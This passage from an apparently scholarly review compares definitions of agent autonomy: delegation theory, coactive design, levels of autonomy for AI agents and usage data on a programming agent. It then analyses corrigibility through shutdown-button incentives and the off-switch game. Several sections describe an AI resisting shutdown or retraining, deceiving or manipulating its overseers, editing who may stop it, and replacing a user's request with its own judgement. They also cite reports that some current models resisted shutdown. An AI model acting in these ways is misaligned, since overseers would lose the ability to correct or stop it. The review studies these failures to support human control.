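The client also has to decide who checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this "control", a narrower meaning than control of a machine. The manager can confirm the booking herself, ask the assistant or someone else to confirm it, or let it go unchecked. A contractor becomes more autonomous from its client when the client specifies the task less fully, gives up more of the checking, or leaves the contractor more decisions. These can vary separately, so a manager might let an assistant plan a whole journey and still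 inspect every ticket.

Falcone and Castelfranchi let the contractor disagree with the client, but only about how to serve the client. They leave out the case that Luck and colleagues care about most, in which the contractor has goals of its own.

### One request, five kinds of help

A contractor also decides how to take up a task, and may not take up exactly what the client delegated. Suppose a manager has a meeting in Geneva at 11:00 and tells a software assistant to book the 7:00 train there.

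| Kind of help | What the contractor does | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Adopts exactly what the client delegated | Books the 7:00 train |
| Overhelp | Does more, without changing the client's plan | Books the 7:00 train and a taxi from the station to the meeting |
| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results by changing the plan | Finds that track repairs will delay the 7:00 past eleven, and books the 6:30 |
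| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also does more | Books the 6:30 and the taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves a goal or interest the client overlooked, and neither performs the task nor fully achieves its result | Sees that she has a hospital appointment that morning, books no train and arranges for her to join by video |

The further the assistant departs from literal help, the more it needs to know and the more likely it is to be wrong about the manager's wishes. It can book the 7:00 train without knowing why she is travelling. To choose the 6:30 instead, it has to know about the meeting, and to cancel the journey, it has to judge that the appointment matters more to her. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that a contractor that solves problems for itself obeys less quickly and passively, and is more likely to do something the client did not expect.

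The same action can fall in different rows of the table, depending on the request. If the manager had asked only to reach Geneva by eleven, booking the 6:30 would be literal help. It is critical help here because she named a train. An engineer who inspected the assistant's code, or watched it make the booking, could not classify the help without knowing what she had asked for. This is perhaps the clearest advantage of the relational view.

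In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (2022), Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi apply the theory to robots that model what their users want and must judge how far to trust that model. Their first experiment was meant to show that a robot that learns to judge this can keep its users satisfied even as it gets worse at reading them. The idea is sensible, because an assistant that often misjudges its user should stay closer to literal help.

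### Both sides can adjust

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents*, describe adjustment as bilateral, because the client and the contractor can both change the contractor's autonomy, and bidirectional, because either can increase or reduce it.

| | More autonomy for the assistant | Less autonomy for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The manager adjusts | Stops checking the tickets | Asks to approve each booking after a mistake |
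| The assistant adjusts | Books a train she did not name | Returns the task because it cannot interpret the visa rules |

Falcone and Castelfranchi trace these changes largely to trust. A client who loses confidence in a contractor takes back some of the planning or checking. A contractor changes its own autonomy when it thinks it can do more than the client believes, or doubts that it can do as much. Because either side can make the change, delegation falls between NASA's procedures, where people chose the settings, and the office assistant Friday, which decided for itself when to hand over control. The phrase "the agent adjusts its own autonomy" can therefore describe a cautious agent as well as a presumptuous one.

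Bilateral does not have to mean equal. Usually the client has entitled the contractor, explicitly or by custom, to help in ways she did not spell out, and she accepts the change without complaint. When she objects, Falcone and Castelfranchi call the result a collaborative conflict, because the contractor was trying to help. They distinguish several reasons for it:

- *Lack of coordination.* A colleague planned to rehearse the presentation with the manager on the 7:00 train. The assistant knew only its own part of the plan, and its improvement ruined the rest.
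- *Disagreement about results.* The manager knows that the 6:30 has an unreliable connection and would have preferred to take her chances with the repairs.
- *Role and status.* The 6:30 is a better choice, but the assistant had no authority to change her travel arrangements.

Better information could settle the first two, but the third can remain even when both sides agree that the assistant was right about the trains. For hyper-critical help, the question of authority becomes one of corrigibility.

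An assistant that asks before it changes the booking avoids most of these conflicts, but Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people delegate partly to get knowledge or quick reactions they lack. If the last seat on the 6:30 will be gone in a minute, an assistant that waits for approval may not be able to help.

Their 1999 paper presents a theoretical framework but no experiment, and it leaves the dynamics of adjustment for later. Frasheri and colleagues simulated one part of those dynamics. Their agents became more willing to help others when they were completing most of their own tasks, and less willing when they were dropping too many. Agents completed more tasks when they were willing to help, but only if few of them needed help. When agents also considered how helpful others had been, the helpful ones could limit how much unhelpful agents exploited them. These results suggest that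 an agent's best level of autonomy depends on the other agents around it, at least in a simple simulated population.

### Interdependence as the thing to design

Delegation still starts with a client who hands a task to someone else. In coactive design, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues go further and treat interdependence, rather than the machine's level of autonomy, as the main thing to design. The designer works out what each party needs from the other at every step, builds ways to provide it, and then checks how those additions change the other dependencies.

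Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard from soft interdependence. In hard interdependence, one party cannot do its part without the other, as when a computer needs approval before it acts. In soft interdependence, a party could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning or a message that a colleague is running late. They suspect that support for soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones. A scale of autonomy doesn't capture soft interdependence, because a machine that can finish the job alone already scores at the top.

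Their criticism of levels goes beyond the misuse of Sheridan and Verplank's table:

- The levels mix work on the task, such as choosing an action, with teamwork, such as reporting it.
- Their order is doubtful. A computer that merely lists options seems to have little autonomy, but if it filters the list and the person has no other source, it may hold most of the power.
- The result depends on where someone draws the boundary of the task. Some cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but not handle traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the race and fully autonomous at following an empty road.
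- A level gives designers no guidance on what to build. They can only try one level, try another and compare.

Johnson and colleagues reworked level 6 to show what interdependence offers instead. They note that for a person to approve an action, the computer has to supply the proposed action, its reasons and its confidence. If a designer lets the computer go straight from listing options to selecting one, without waiting for a request, the computer gains autonomy, but in their analysis the person loses the chance to direct the choice and never sees the options.

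Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when designers increase an agent's autonomy and neglect other parts of the design. Each of 24 students worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other. The agent had four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student had to command every movement, and at the second, one command could cover several movements. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour, and at the highest, the agent did everything after a single command. The agent made no mistakes in carrying out its task and reported only when it had finished.

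As the agent's autonomy increased, the students found it less of a burden but had more trouble telling what it was doing or would do next. With the most autonomous agent, the two players more often carried blocks of the same colour and got in each other's way. Five of the ten blocks lost in the experiment were lost in that condition.

The evidence on overall performance is weaker. Average completion times stopped improving at the highest level of autonomy, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Of the students, 83% were not fastest with the most autonomous agent, but with four conditions, chance alone would give 75%. The experiment also had no highly autonomous agent that kept its partner informed. It therefore supports the claim that an autonomous agent is hard to follow when it works silently, but it doesn't show that designing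 for interdependence produces better results.

### What defenders of levels reply

Sheridan has conceded part of the criticism. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as writing in 2018 that levels of automation were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". He cited the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context. His statement is also a modest defence of the levels, because their lack of design guidance is not a flaw if they only describe who does what in a single decision.

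The engineer David Kaber offered a fuller defence of levels of automation in the lead paper of a journal's special issue. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he took up several conceptual objections, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Part of the debate that followed was about whether data on human performance could make levels useful for prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed Kaber's willingness to include teamwork and trust in the models but were doubtful about the data. They cited a 1985 review which found that methods for dividing work between people and machines already presumed large amounts of such data, decades after Fitts had called for it.

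The critics seem right that a level is a poor basis for designing a whole system. But one line stating the level can still give an operator important information, such as that the machine will act in ten seconds unless someone stops it. An analysis of interdependence takes much longer to read and applies only to the activity its designer had in mind.

### The same agent with an accountant and a beginner

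Suppose an accountant and a first-time freelancer use the same program to prepare tax returns. The program sorts receipts, proposes deductions and submits the return only after the user approves it. The accountant could do this work herself and uses the program to save time. The freelancer couldn't do it alone and approves whatever the program proposes.

Under Luck and colleagues' definition, the two copies do not differ in autonomy. If the program has no motivations of its own, it is not autonomous in either office. Both copies are also at level 5 on the ten-level scale, because submission requires approval. These answers are correct but incomplete, and they are useful to the program's maker, who has to describe the product before knowing who will buy it.

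Dependence theory reveals a difference, though mostly between the users. The program depends on both users for receipts, but only the freelancer depends on the program for knowledge of tax law. When the program cannot tell whether a dinner was a business expense under the rules, the accountant can help it decide, but the freelancer can only supply the facts about the dinner.

Delegation theory gives the most direct answer, which is that a program's autonomy depends on how much the user specifies and checks. The accountant specifies how to treat each kind of expense and checks the result. The freelancer says "do my taxes" and doesn't check the result, even though the program has an approval button. The program therefore has more autonomy with the freelancer. The two users may also want different kinds of help. An unrequested change to the accountant's categories could cause a collaborative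 conflict, while the freelancer might be grateful for the change or never notice it.

A coactive designer would then ask what each user needs to do their part. The accountant needs to see the rule behind each deduction and correct it quickly. The freelancer needs an explanation in ordinary language and a warning when a decision needs a professional. Moving the program to a lower level of autonomy would help neither of them much, because more requests for approval would slow the accountant down and give the freelancer more buttons to press.

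The relational views explain this case better, because all the differences that matter are outside the program. But these views are less convenient for testing or certifying the program. An evaluator who wants one rating would have to specify a typical user, and the rating would apply only to people like that user.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Language-model agents, which use a language model to plan and to operate software tools, have brought levels back into fashion. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role:

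| Level | The user's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and pass work back and forth |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user can watch and switch it off |

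"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and where it operates, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy. The paper also proposes that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, which is a step towards the relational view, but the developer still sets the role, and the user may be unable to fill it. At level 3, the tax program would consult both the accountant and the freelancer, though only the accountant has expertise to offer. At level 4, an approver who cannot judge the request is close to being an observer. The scale therefore describes the involvement the developer designed for, which may differ from how involved the user actually is.

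Other frameworks from 2025 treat autonomy more as a property of the agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) makes it one of four dimensions of an agent's profile, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues) ranks systems by how much control passes from people to the model, up to a model that writes and runs its own code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues) proposes scoring the code that surrounds the model for its possible impact and the oversight it allows. This is cheap and fairly safe because an inspector doesn't have to run the agent. But the code can show only that an approval step exists, not whether the person approving reads the request.

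### What happens when people use the agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked instead at how people use an agent, drawing on records of their work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks.

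The evaluation group METR measures something closer to self-sufficiency by estimating how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was nearly five hours. METR counts the human's working time, whereas Anthropic's figure of 45 minutes counted the agent's, and an agent may need far less time than a person for the same task. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people gave agents less autonomy than the agents could handle.

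Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users resembles the case of the accountant and the freelancer. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently stopped approving every action and started watching for moments when they needed to step in. A scale that counts only approvals would show them giving up control and would miss their more frequent interruptions.

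The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience, since people who keep using a programming agent may be better programmers to begin with, or may give it different work. Long use also isn't the same as expertise. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so both the agent and its users were reducing its autonomy, as Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory allows. Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent exercises.

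## What the choice of definition means for corrigibility

When a programming agent stops to ask for clarification, it reduces its own autonomy because it has judged that it needs help. Corrigibility is about what happens when a person judges that the agent should stop and the agent may disagree. That person's powers differ greatly between the definitions of adjustable autonomy, adaptive automation, sliding autonomy and mixed initiative.

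### Four conditions and a reason to resist

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist one. They set at least four conditions:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
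2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The words "regard as" mean that the creators decide what counts as a correction, so an agent that accepts only the corrections it agrees with is not corrigible.

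An agent's reason to resist correction comes from having a goal at all. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and its programmers realise that they should have given it a different function, U*. If they replace U with U*, the agent will stop working towards U, so the change scores badly by U. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it has no survival instinct and isn't malfunctioning. It may understand that the programmers intended U*, but it still rates outcomes by U.

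Programmers may need to make such a change for several reasons. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that has the goal of pleasing users and ends up flattering them. An agent may also generalise badly to situations unlike its training, or its developers may change their minds after they deploy it, even if it works exactly as they intended.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports experiments in which some current models resisted shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions often reduced the resistance.

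### What shutting down should be worth

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses its button, but Soares and colleagues show why the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if it carries on, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent could deceive them to lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9.

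| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Deceive to prevent a press | Deceive to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 5, the agent does best by reassuring the programmers, and with a reward of 15, it does best by alarming them. A reward of 10 removes both incentives. But the easier deception is, the more closely the reward has to match the value of the work, and that value changes as the work progresses.

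Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the agent's reward so that it always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues found that this fails in other ways. If the agent writes software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even a small inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a shutdown.

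The agent can also gain by pressing its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The adjustment then gives the agent 10 in either case.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only subsystems that also obey it, and otherwise does its job. They had no solution that met all five requirements. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, still knew of no algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class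 of problems in which the agent can, among other things, shut itself down or tamper with its reward. The proof doesn't cover agents that keep several goals separate and rank them, as the office assistant Friday did when it ranked its users' constraints above expected utility.

### Whether the problem is as hard as it looks

Thorstad doubts that these results show it would be hard to shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with staying switched on. Thorstad's example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but also prefer to stop if someone asks.

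This is a good reply to a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which assumes that the agent cares about the consequences of pressing or blocking the button but not about the act of interfering with it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably block the button. Thorstad points out that a request can change both the agent's beliefs and its preferences. It can change beliefs because it suggests that something is badly wrong, and preferences because ignoring a request is a different history from never having received one.

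The dog example shows that a preference can sensibly depend on a request. Because the dog has already learned to obey, the example doesn't show how reliably developers can train such a preference. If the request works only by changing the agent's beliefs, a sufficiently confident agent may still carry on.

Thorstad also warns of a "safety tax", the performance that developers give up for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In one simple game, an agent collects coins for two steps but can press a button to gain three more steps. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. This wastes useful time if the button stands for recharging a battery, but it is what the training is meant to achieve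 if the button stands for delaying a shutdown that the agent's overseers want.

### The off-switch game

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) groups the main approaches under indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. Ignorance means building an agent that is unaware of human oversight and so has no reason to work against it. Uncertainty means making the agent unsure of its own goal, so that it can learn something useful from a person's decision to switch it off.

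*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops the uncertainty approach with a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If it switches itself off, the utility is 0. If it defers to a human who always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10, or 9.

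A human who errs at rate e will sometimes stop a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. The expected utility of deferring is then:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

Deferring is better than acting when 9 − 11e is more than 7, so e must be below 2/11, or about 0.18. The robot should therefore defer to a human who errs one time in ten, but should act if the human errs one time in four.

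The robot therefore needs to be unsure of its own judgement and to trust the human's enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes should not defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press an off switch.

The original analysis of the off-switch game assumed that people err less when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped these assumptions and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes and however irrational the human is.

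Overconfidence makes human correction more valuable in this game, but it also makes the robot less likely to accept it. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 when it is really 0.9. It will then defer only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot acts on its own and achieves an expected value of 7, although deferring would have achieved 8.45.

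Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn about the human's preferences only from the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide for itself.

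### The same calculation as Friday's

Friday faced the same choice, without the off switch, when deciding whether to ask its user about a meeting. In the terms used by Scerri and colleagues, the expected quality of the decision is 7 if the agent makes it and 9 − 11e if the user does, where e is the user's error rate. If the user replies instantly, Scerri and colleagues' rule is that the agent hands over the decision when 9 − 11e is more than 7, as in the off-switch game. If waiting for the reply lowers the value to the team by 1, the agent hands over the decision only when e is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

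Friday's designers assumed that users who replied were right, as the off-switch game does when e = 0. But Friday's users often did not reply, so Friday needed a way to take back a decision it had handed to them. The robot in the off-switch game does not need one, because the human always answers, and the game ends if the human switches the robot off.

In both cases, the agent decides whether to defer based on its own estimates of how good its judgement is, how good the person's is and what is at stake. The person can supply evidence, but the agent decides how much weight to give it. Scerri and colleagues attribute a simpler rule to Gunderson and Martin, under which the agent gives up control whenever its uncertainty is high. Even this rule relies on the agent to notice that it is uncertain.

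This is reasonable for meetings, where the user and the agent want roughly the same thing and the designers can correct the agent's estimates later. It is less reassuring as a basis for corrigibility, because the agent's estimates may be among the things its programmers need to correct. Carey and Everitt make this criticism of the wider method behind the off-switch game, noting that an agent with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore instructions meant to correct important errors.

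### Limits outside the agent and inside its reasoning

KAoS policies avoid this dependence because an enforcer outside the agent blocks forbidden actions, whatever the agent has estimated. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly recommends that, if nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, regulators should rely on gates and permissions that limit in advance what the agent can do, and on external layers that don't need its cooperation.

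*The Law of Stop* also explains that AI is harder to stop than ordinary machinery because a system may be able to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry and concluded that designers should not rely on restraint, because a very intelligent agent might get around limits that seemed solid to the people who built them. They compared an agent that would defeat its stop mechanism to a toaster that would burn the bread, and said designers should redesign the toaster rather than add a cooling device to fight the heat.

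These positions are more compatible than they sound. Soares and colleagues give a good reason not to build an agent that needs restraining. But developers may build one by accident, and a regulator usually cannot tell from outside whether they have, so an external limit is still useful if someone can enforce it.

The hard constraints that users place on Friday lie between the two approaches, because they are part of the agent's own planning but take priority over expected utility. They are therefore stronger than a penalty, which Soares and colleagues reject because the agent would still search for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception did not cover. A constraint has a milder version of the same weakness. If a user forbids meetings at exactly 12:00, the planner may choose 12:15. The user can forbid the whole lunch hour, but listing every way of discouraging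 someone from pressing a button would be much harder.

### One request to stop

Suppose a company's AI agent is moving customer records to a new database overnight. The engineer on duty notices something odd and tells the agent to stop, but the agent estimates that finishing would be better. The outcome depends on who may lower the agent's autonomy, who may raise it again and who may change those rights.

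| Arrangement | Who may lower autonomy | Who may raise it | Who may change that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive automation (Vogl and colleagues) | The machine | The machine | Not specified |
| Adaptable automation (Vogl and colleagues) | The operator | The operator | Not specified |
| Adjustable autonomy by policy (Bradshaw and colleagues) | Authorised people and some of the system's own software | The same | Whoever administers the policies |
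| Adjustable autonomy by the agent (Scerri and colleagues) | The agent | The agent | The user, in part, through constraints |
| Sliding autonomy, system initiative (Sellner and colleagues) | The robots' software | The robots' software | Not specified |
| Sliding autonomy, mixed initiative (Sellner and colleagues) | Either side | Either side | Not specified |
| Mixed initiative with negotiated roles (Allen) | Both, by agreement | Both, by agreement | Not specified |
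| Mixed initiative (Jiang and Arkin) | The human, by seizing control | The machine, by seizing it back | Not specified |
| Corrigibility (Soares and colleagues) | The programmers | The programmers | The programmers, whose ability to do so the agent must preserve |

If the engineer asks the agent to stop, it does so under adaptable automation, but under adaptive automation it stops only if its criterion for changing the level of automation takes such requests into account. Executive logic would let the engineer refuse the final switch to the new database, but not necessarily halt the copying before it. Under KAoS, an administrator could withdraw the agent's permission to write to the database, and its next attempt to write would fail.

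An agent like Friday would stop if it had already handed the decision to the engineer, or if a constraint required it to. Otherwise it would treat the engineer's request to stop as one more piece of evidence. Under system-initiative sliding autonomy, the engineer would have to wait for the agent to ask for help. An agent with negotiated roles might offer to finish the current batch first. Under Jiang and Arkin's definition, the agent might have the authority to take the task back a minute later.

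A corrigible agent stops when told to, doesn't hide the odd result that worried the engineer, and makes sure that any helper programs it has started stop too. The last two duties come from the second and fourth conditions, and a definition that covers only transfers of control would leave them out.

The last column shows the largest gap. Most of the older definitions specify who may change the level of autonomy but not who may change that rule. An agent that obeyed every request to stop, but could edit the list of people allowed to make those requests, would count as adaptable under the usual definition. It would fail the fourth condition as soon as it removed the engineer from the list.

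Even a corrigible agent needs some discretion over how to stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should halt its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first make the site safe. The database agent might point out that stopping halfway through a record would corrupt it. But this discretion could also let it argue that finishing the job is the safest way to stop.

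### A right to hand over and a duty to yield

In much of the work on adjustable autonomy, the agent may choose to hand control to a person. Corrigibility requires the agent to give up control when a person asks. An agent can have either property without the other. Friday, for example, could hand over a decision whenever it expected the team to benefit, but it didn't have to unless a constraint applied. A simple machine with a power switch can be turned off every time, but it cannot ask for help.

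The difference matters most when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that hands over control when it is unsure does so only in cases it recognises as difficult. If the database agent has misread the format of the records but is certain that it read them correctly, it will not hand over control, and the engineer can stop it only if the agent has a duty to yield.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines the right and the duty. It calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when developers or users intervene or, more generally, if it helps to keep them informed and in control. It warns that such a system may have to check in more often than people would like. This is a drawback of the broader definition, because a duty to stop on request takes up no one's time until someone makes a request.

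The DeepMind document also cites Ben Shneiderman's point that a self-driving car can combine high automation with a high degree of human control. The car does all the driving, but the passenger chooses the destination and can tell the car to stop at any time.

Researchers also disagree over whether an agent may lower its own autonomy. Thornley requires that the agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because an agent that foresees a catastrophe from its own actions perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. The original worry was that an agent might behave badly in order to be switched off. A ban on manipulation would address this and still let the agent say openly that it should stop.

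### Mixed initiative with a reserved veto

Mixed initiative allows both the human and the agent to take the lead, and it conflicts with corrigibility when both have the same right to take control. If an engineer can take control from the agent and the agent can take it back, the engineer's instruction holds only until the agent disagrees. Negotiating over control is milder but has the same problem, because an agent that must consent to its own shutdown can refuse.

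The conflict disappears if people and the agent share initiative over the task but people keep the final say over the agent's autonomy. The database agent could then propose a different order of work, point out the engineer's mistakes and lead most of the migration, but it would still have to stop when told. Some mixed-initiative systems already work roughly this way. In the one by Adams and colleagues, for example, the human prevailed in any conflict.

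A machine can override the person at its controls and still be corrigible if it obeys the people responsible for it. A car that takes over from a drowsy driver, or a fighter aircraft that pulls up when its pilot has blacked out, is useful because it doesn't wait for permission. The air force can still switch off or modify the system that overrides its pilots. A car may ignore a toddler and still be corrigible if it obeys the parents or the manufacturer. The reserved veto therefore has to belong to someone in particular, and "the human" is too vague.

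*Corrigibility* defines the term with reference to an agent's programmers, while the DeepMind document refers to developers or users. If the engineer says stop and the agent's developer says continue, an agent corrigible to one of them may resist the other.

A related problem in delegation theory is hyper-critical help, in which a contractor sets aside the client's request to serve an interest the client has overlooked. The database agent might reason that the engineer is tired and will regret the interruption, and it may be right. A corrigible agent can tell the engineer so, but it cannot replace the request to stop with something it thinks would serve the engineer better.

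### Whose property corrigibility is

*Corrigibility* describes mainly a disposition of the agent. Its aim is a system that never has an incentive to resist, as opposed to one that would like to resist but cannot. Carey and Everitt took a more relational view and defined a variant of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- *Obedience.* If someone asks the agent to shut down, it does so with certainty: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request and S = 0 is a shutdown that includes any subagents. The "do" means that this has to hold for any request, even one that the person would not in fact have made.
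- *Vigilance.* The human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, it would be better than letting the agent continue.
- *Caution.* The agent can always be shut down without expected harm. This prevents it from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

They prove that an agent with all three properties has a non-negative expected utility for the human. The caution condition also covers how the database agent should stop. If it moves the records in small batches and keeps the old copy until the end, the engineer can interrupt it at any point without damage.

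Vigilance depends partly on the human. If the engineer falls asleep, the agent is no longer shutdown instructable, even though its software hasn't changed. Carey and Everitt accept this and call shutdown instructability "a joint property of the agent and human". They also define it by what the agent does, whereas Soares and colleagues refer to what the agent attempts. Behaviour is easier to test because the tester doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings.

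The behavioural definition permits some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Since the overall result is good, a vigilant human would not ask it to stop, so the agent would satisfy the definition. It would fail the second of the original four conditions, which rules out attempts at manipulation regardless of what good the agent does.

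Good results can also occur without human control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instructions and then does the opposite of what the user says, but still shuts down whenever the user would truly have wanted it to. They call this shutdown alignment. Shutdown alignment would be convenient when nobody can watch the agent, but the user has no way to stop the chatbot if it misjudges what they want.

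*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers why an agent far more capable than people would accept limits it could overcome. It might value accepting them, but then someone must have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its architecture might make evasion impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this for an agent that capable. Or it might be unable to evade them, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. The agent might also reason its way to corrigibility because human trust is useful or worth having, though this may only be another way of having the right values.

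Values are a disposition of the agent, but the other two explanations also depend on its surroundings, so a stronger agent or a weaker enforcer could change the answer. People's actions after a shutdown matter too. *The Law of Stop* discusses a 2026 proposal by Vincent Conitzer whose guarantee depends on developers no longer creating stronger AI once a system has shut itself down, which no engineer can build into the system.

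It seems best to use "corrigible" only for the agent's disposition and to say whom it is corrigible to. Whether people can correct the agent depends on the agent, the overseer and the means of enforcement together. An obedient agent will go uncorrected if its overseer is asleep, and people who control an unwilling agent's power supply may be able to stop it quite easily. An evaluator who tests only whether the off switch works could mistake the unwilling agent for a corrigible one until it becomes capable enough to get round the switch.

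### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a related idea that began in the debate on autonomous weapons as the demand that people, not machines, decide when to use lethal force. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues apply it to AI more widely in *Let Me Take Over* (2021), arguing that the presence of a human is not enough because that person may lack the information to judge a decision or the ability to influence the parts of the system that matter.

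Methnani and colleagues adopt two requirements from earlier work. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the moral reasons relevant to its situation. *Tracing* means that investigators can follow an action back to at least one person who understood and accepted responsibility for it. They propose variable autonomy as a way to meet these requirements, because the user can take or give up control of some or all of the system, and because its designers have to consider explicitly what the operator knows and can do.

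Their version gives the user the right to change the agent's autonomy, so it is closer to corrigibility than Friday's approach. But an agent can satisfy either idea and fail the other. Investigators might be able to trace every action of a system that nobody can stop, and a corrigible agent might obey an overseer who has bad reasons or who will never answer for the result. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target because it doesn't require developers to specify all of human value. That makes corrigibility easier to define than tracking, but it doesn't protect bystanders from whoever controls the agent.

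Methnani and colleagues also discuss the human-in-command role, in which people set the conditions under which a system operates and decide how to evaluate and sanction it. This role helps fill the gap in most definitions of changeable autonomy because it includes authority over the rules as well as individual decisions. It still depends on the system not interfering with that authority.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

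A practical engineer might say that once a design document states who may start, stop and veto each change, it makes no difference whether the result is called adjustable autonomy or mixed initiative.

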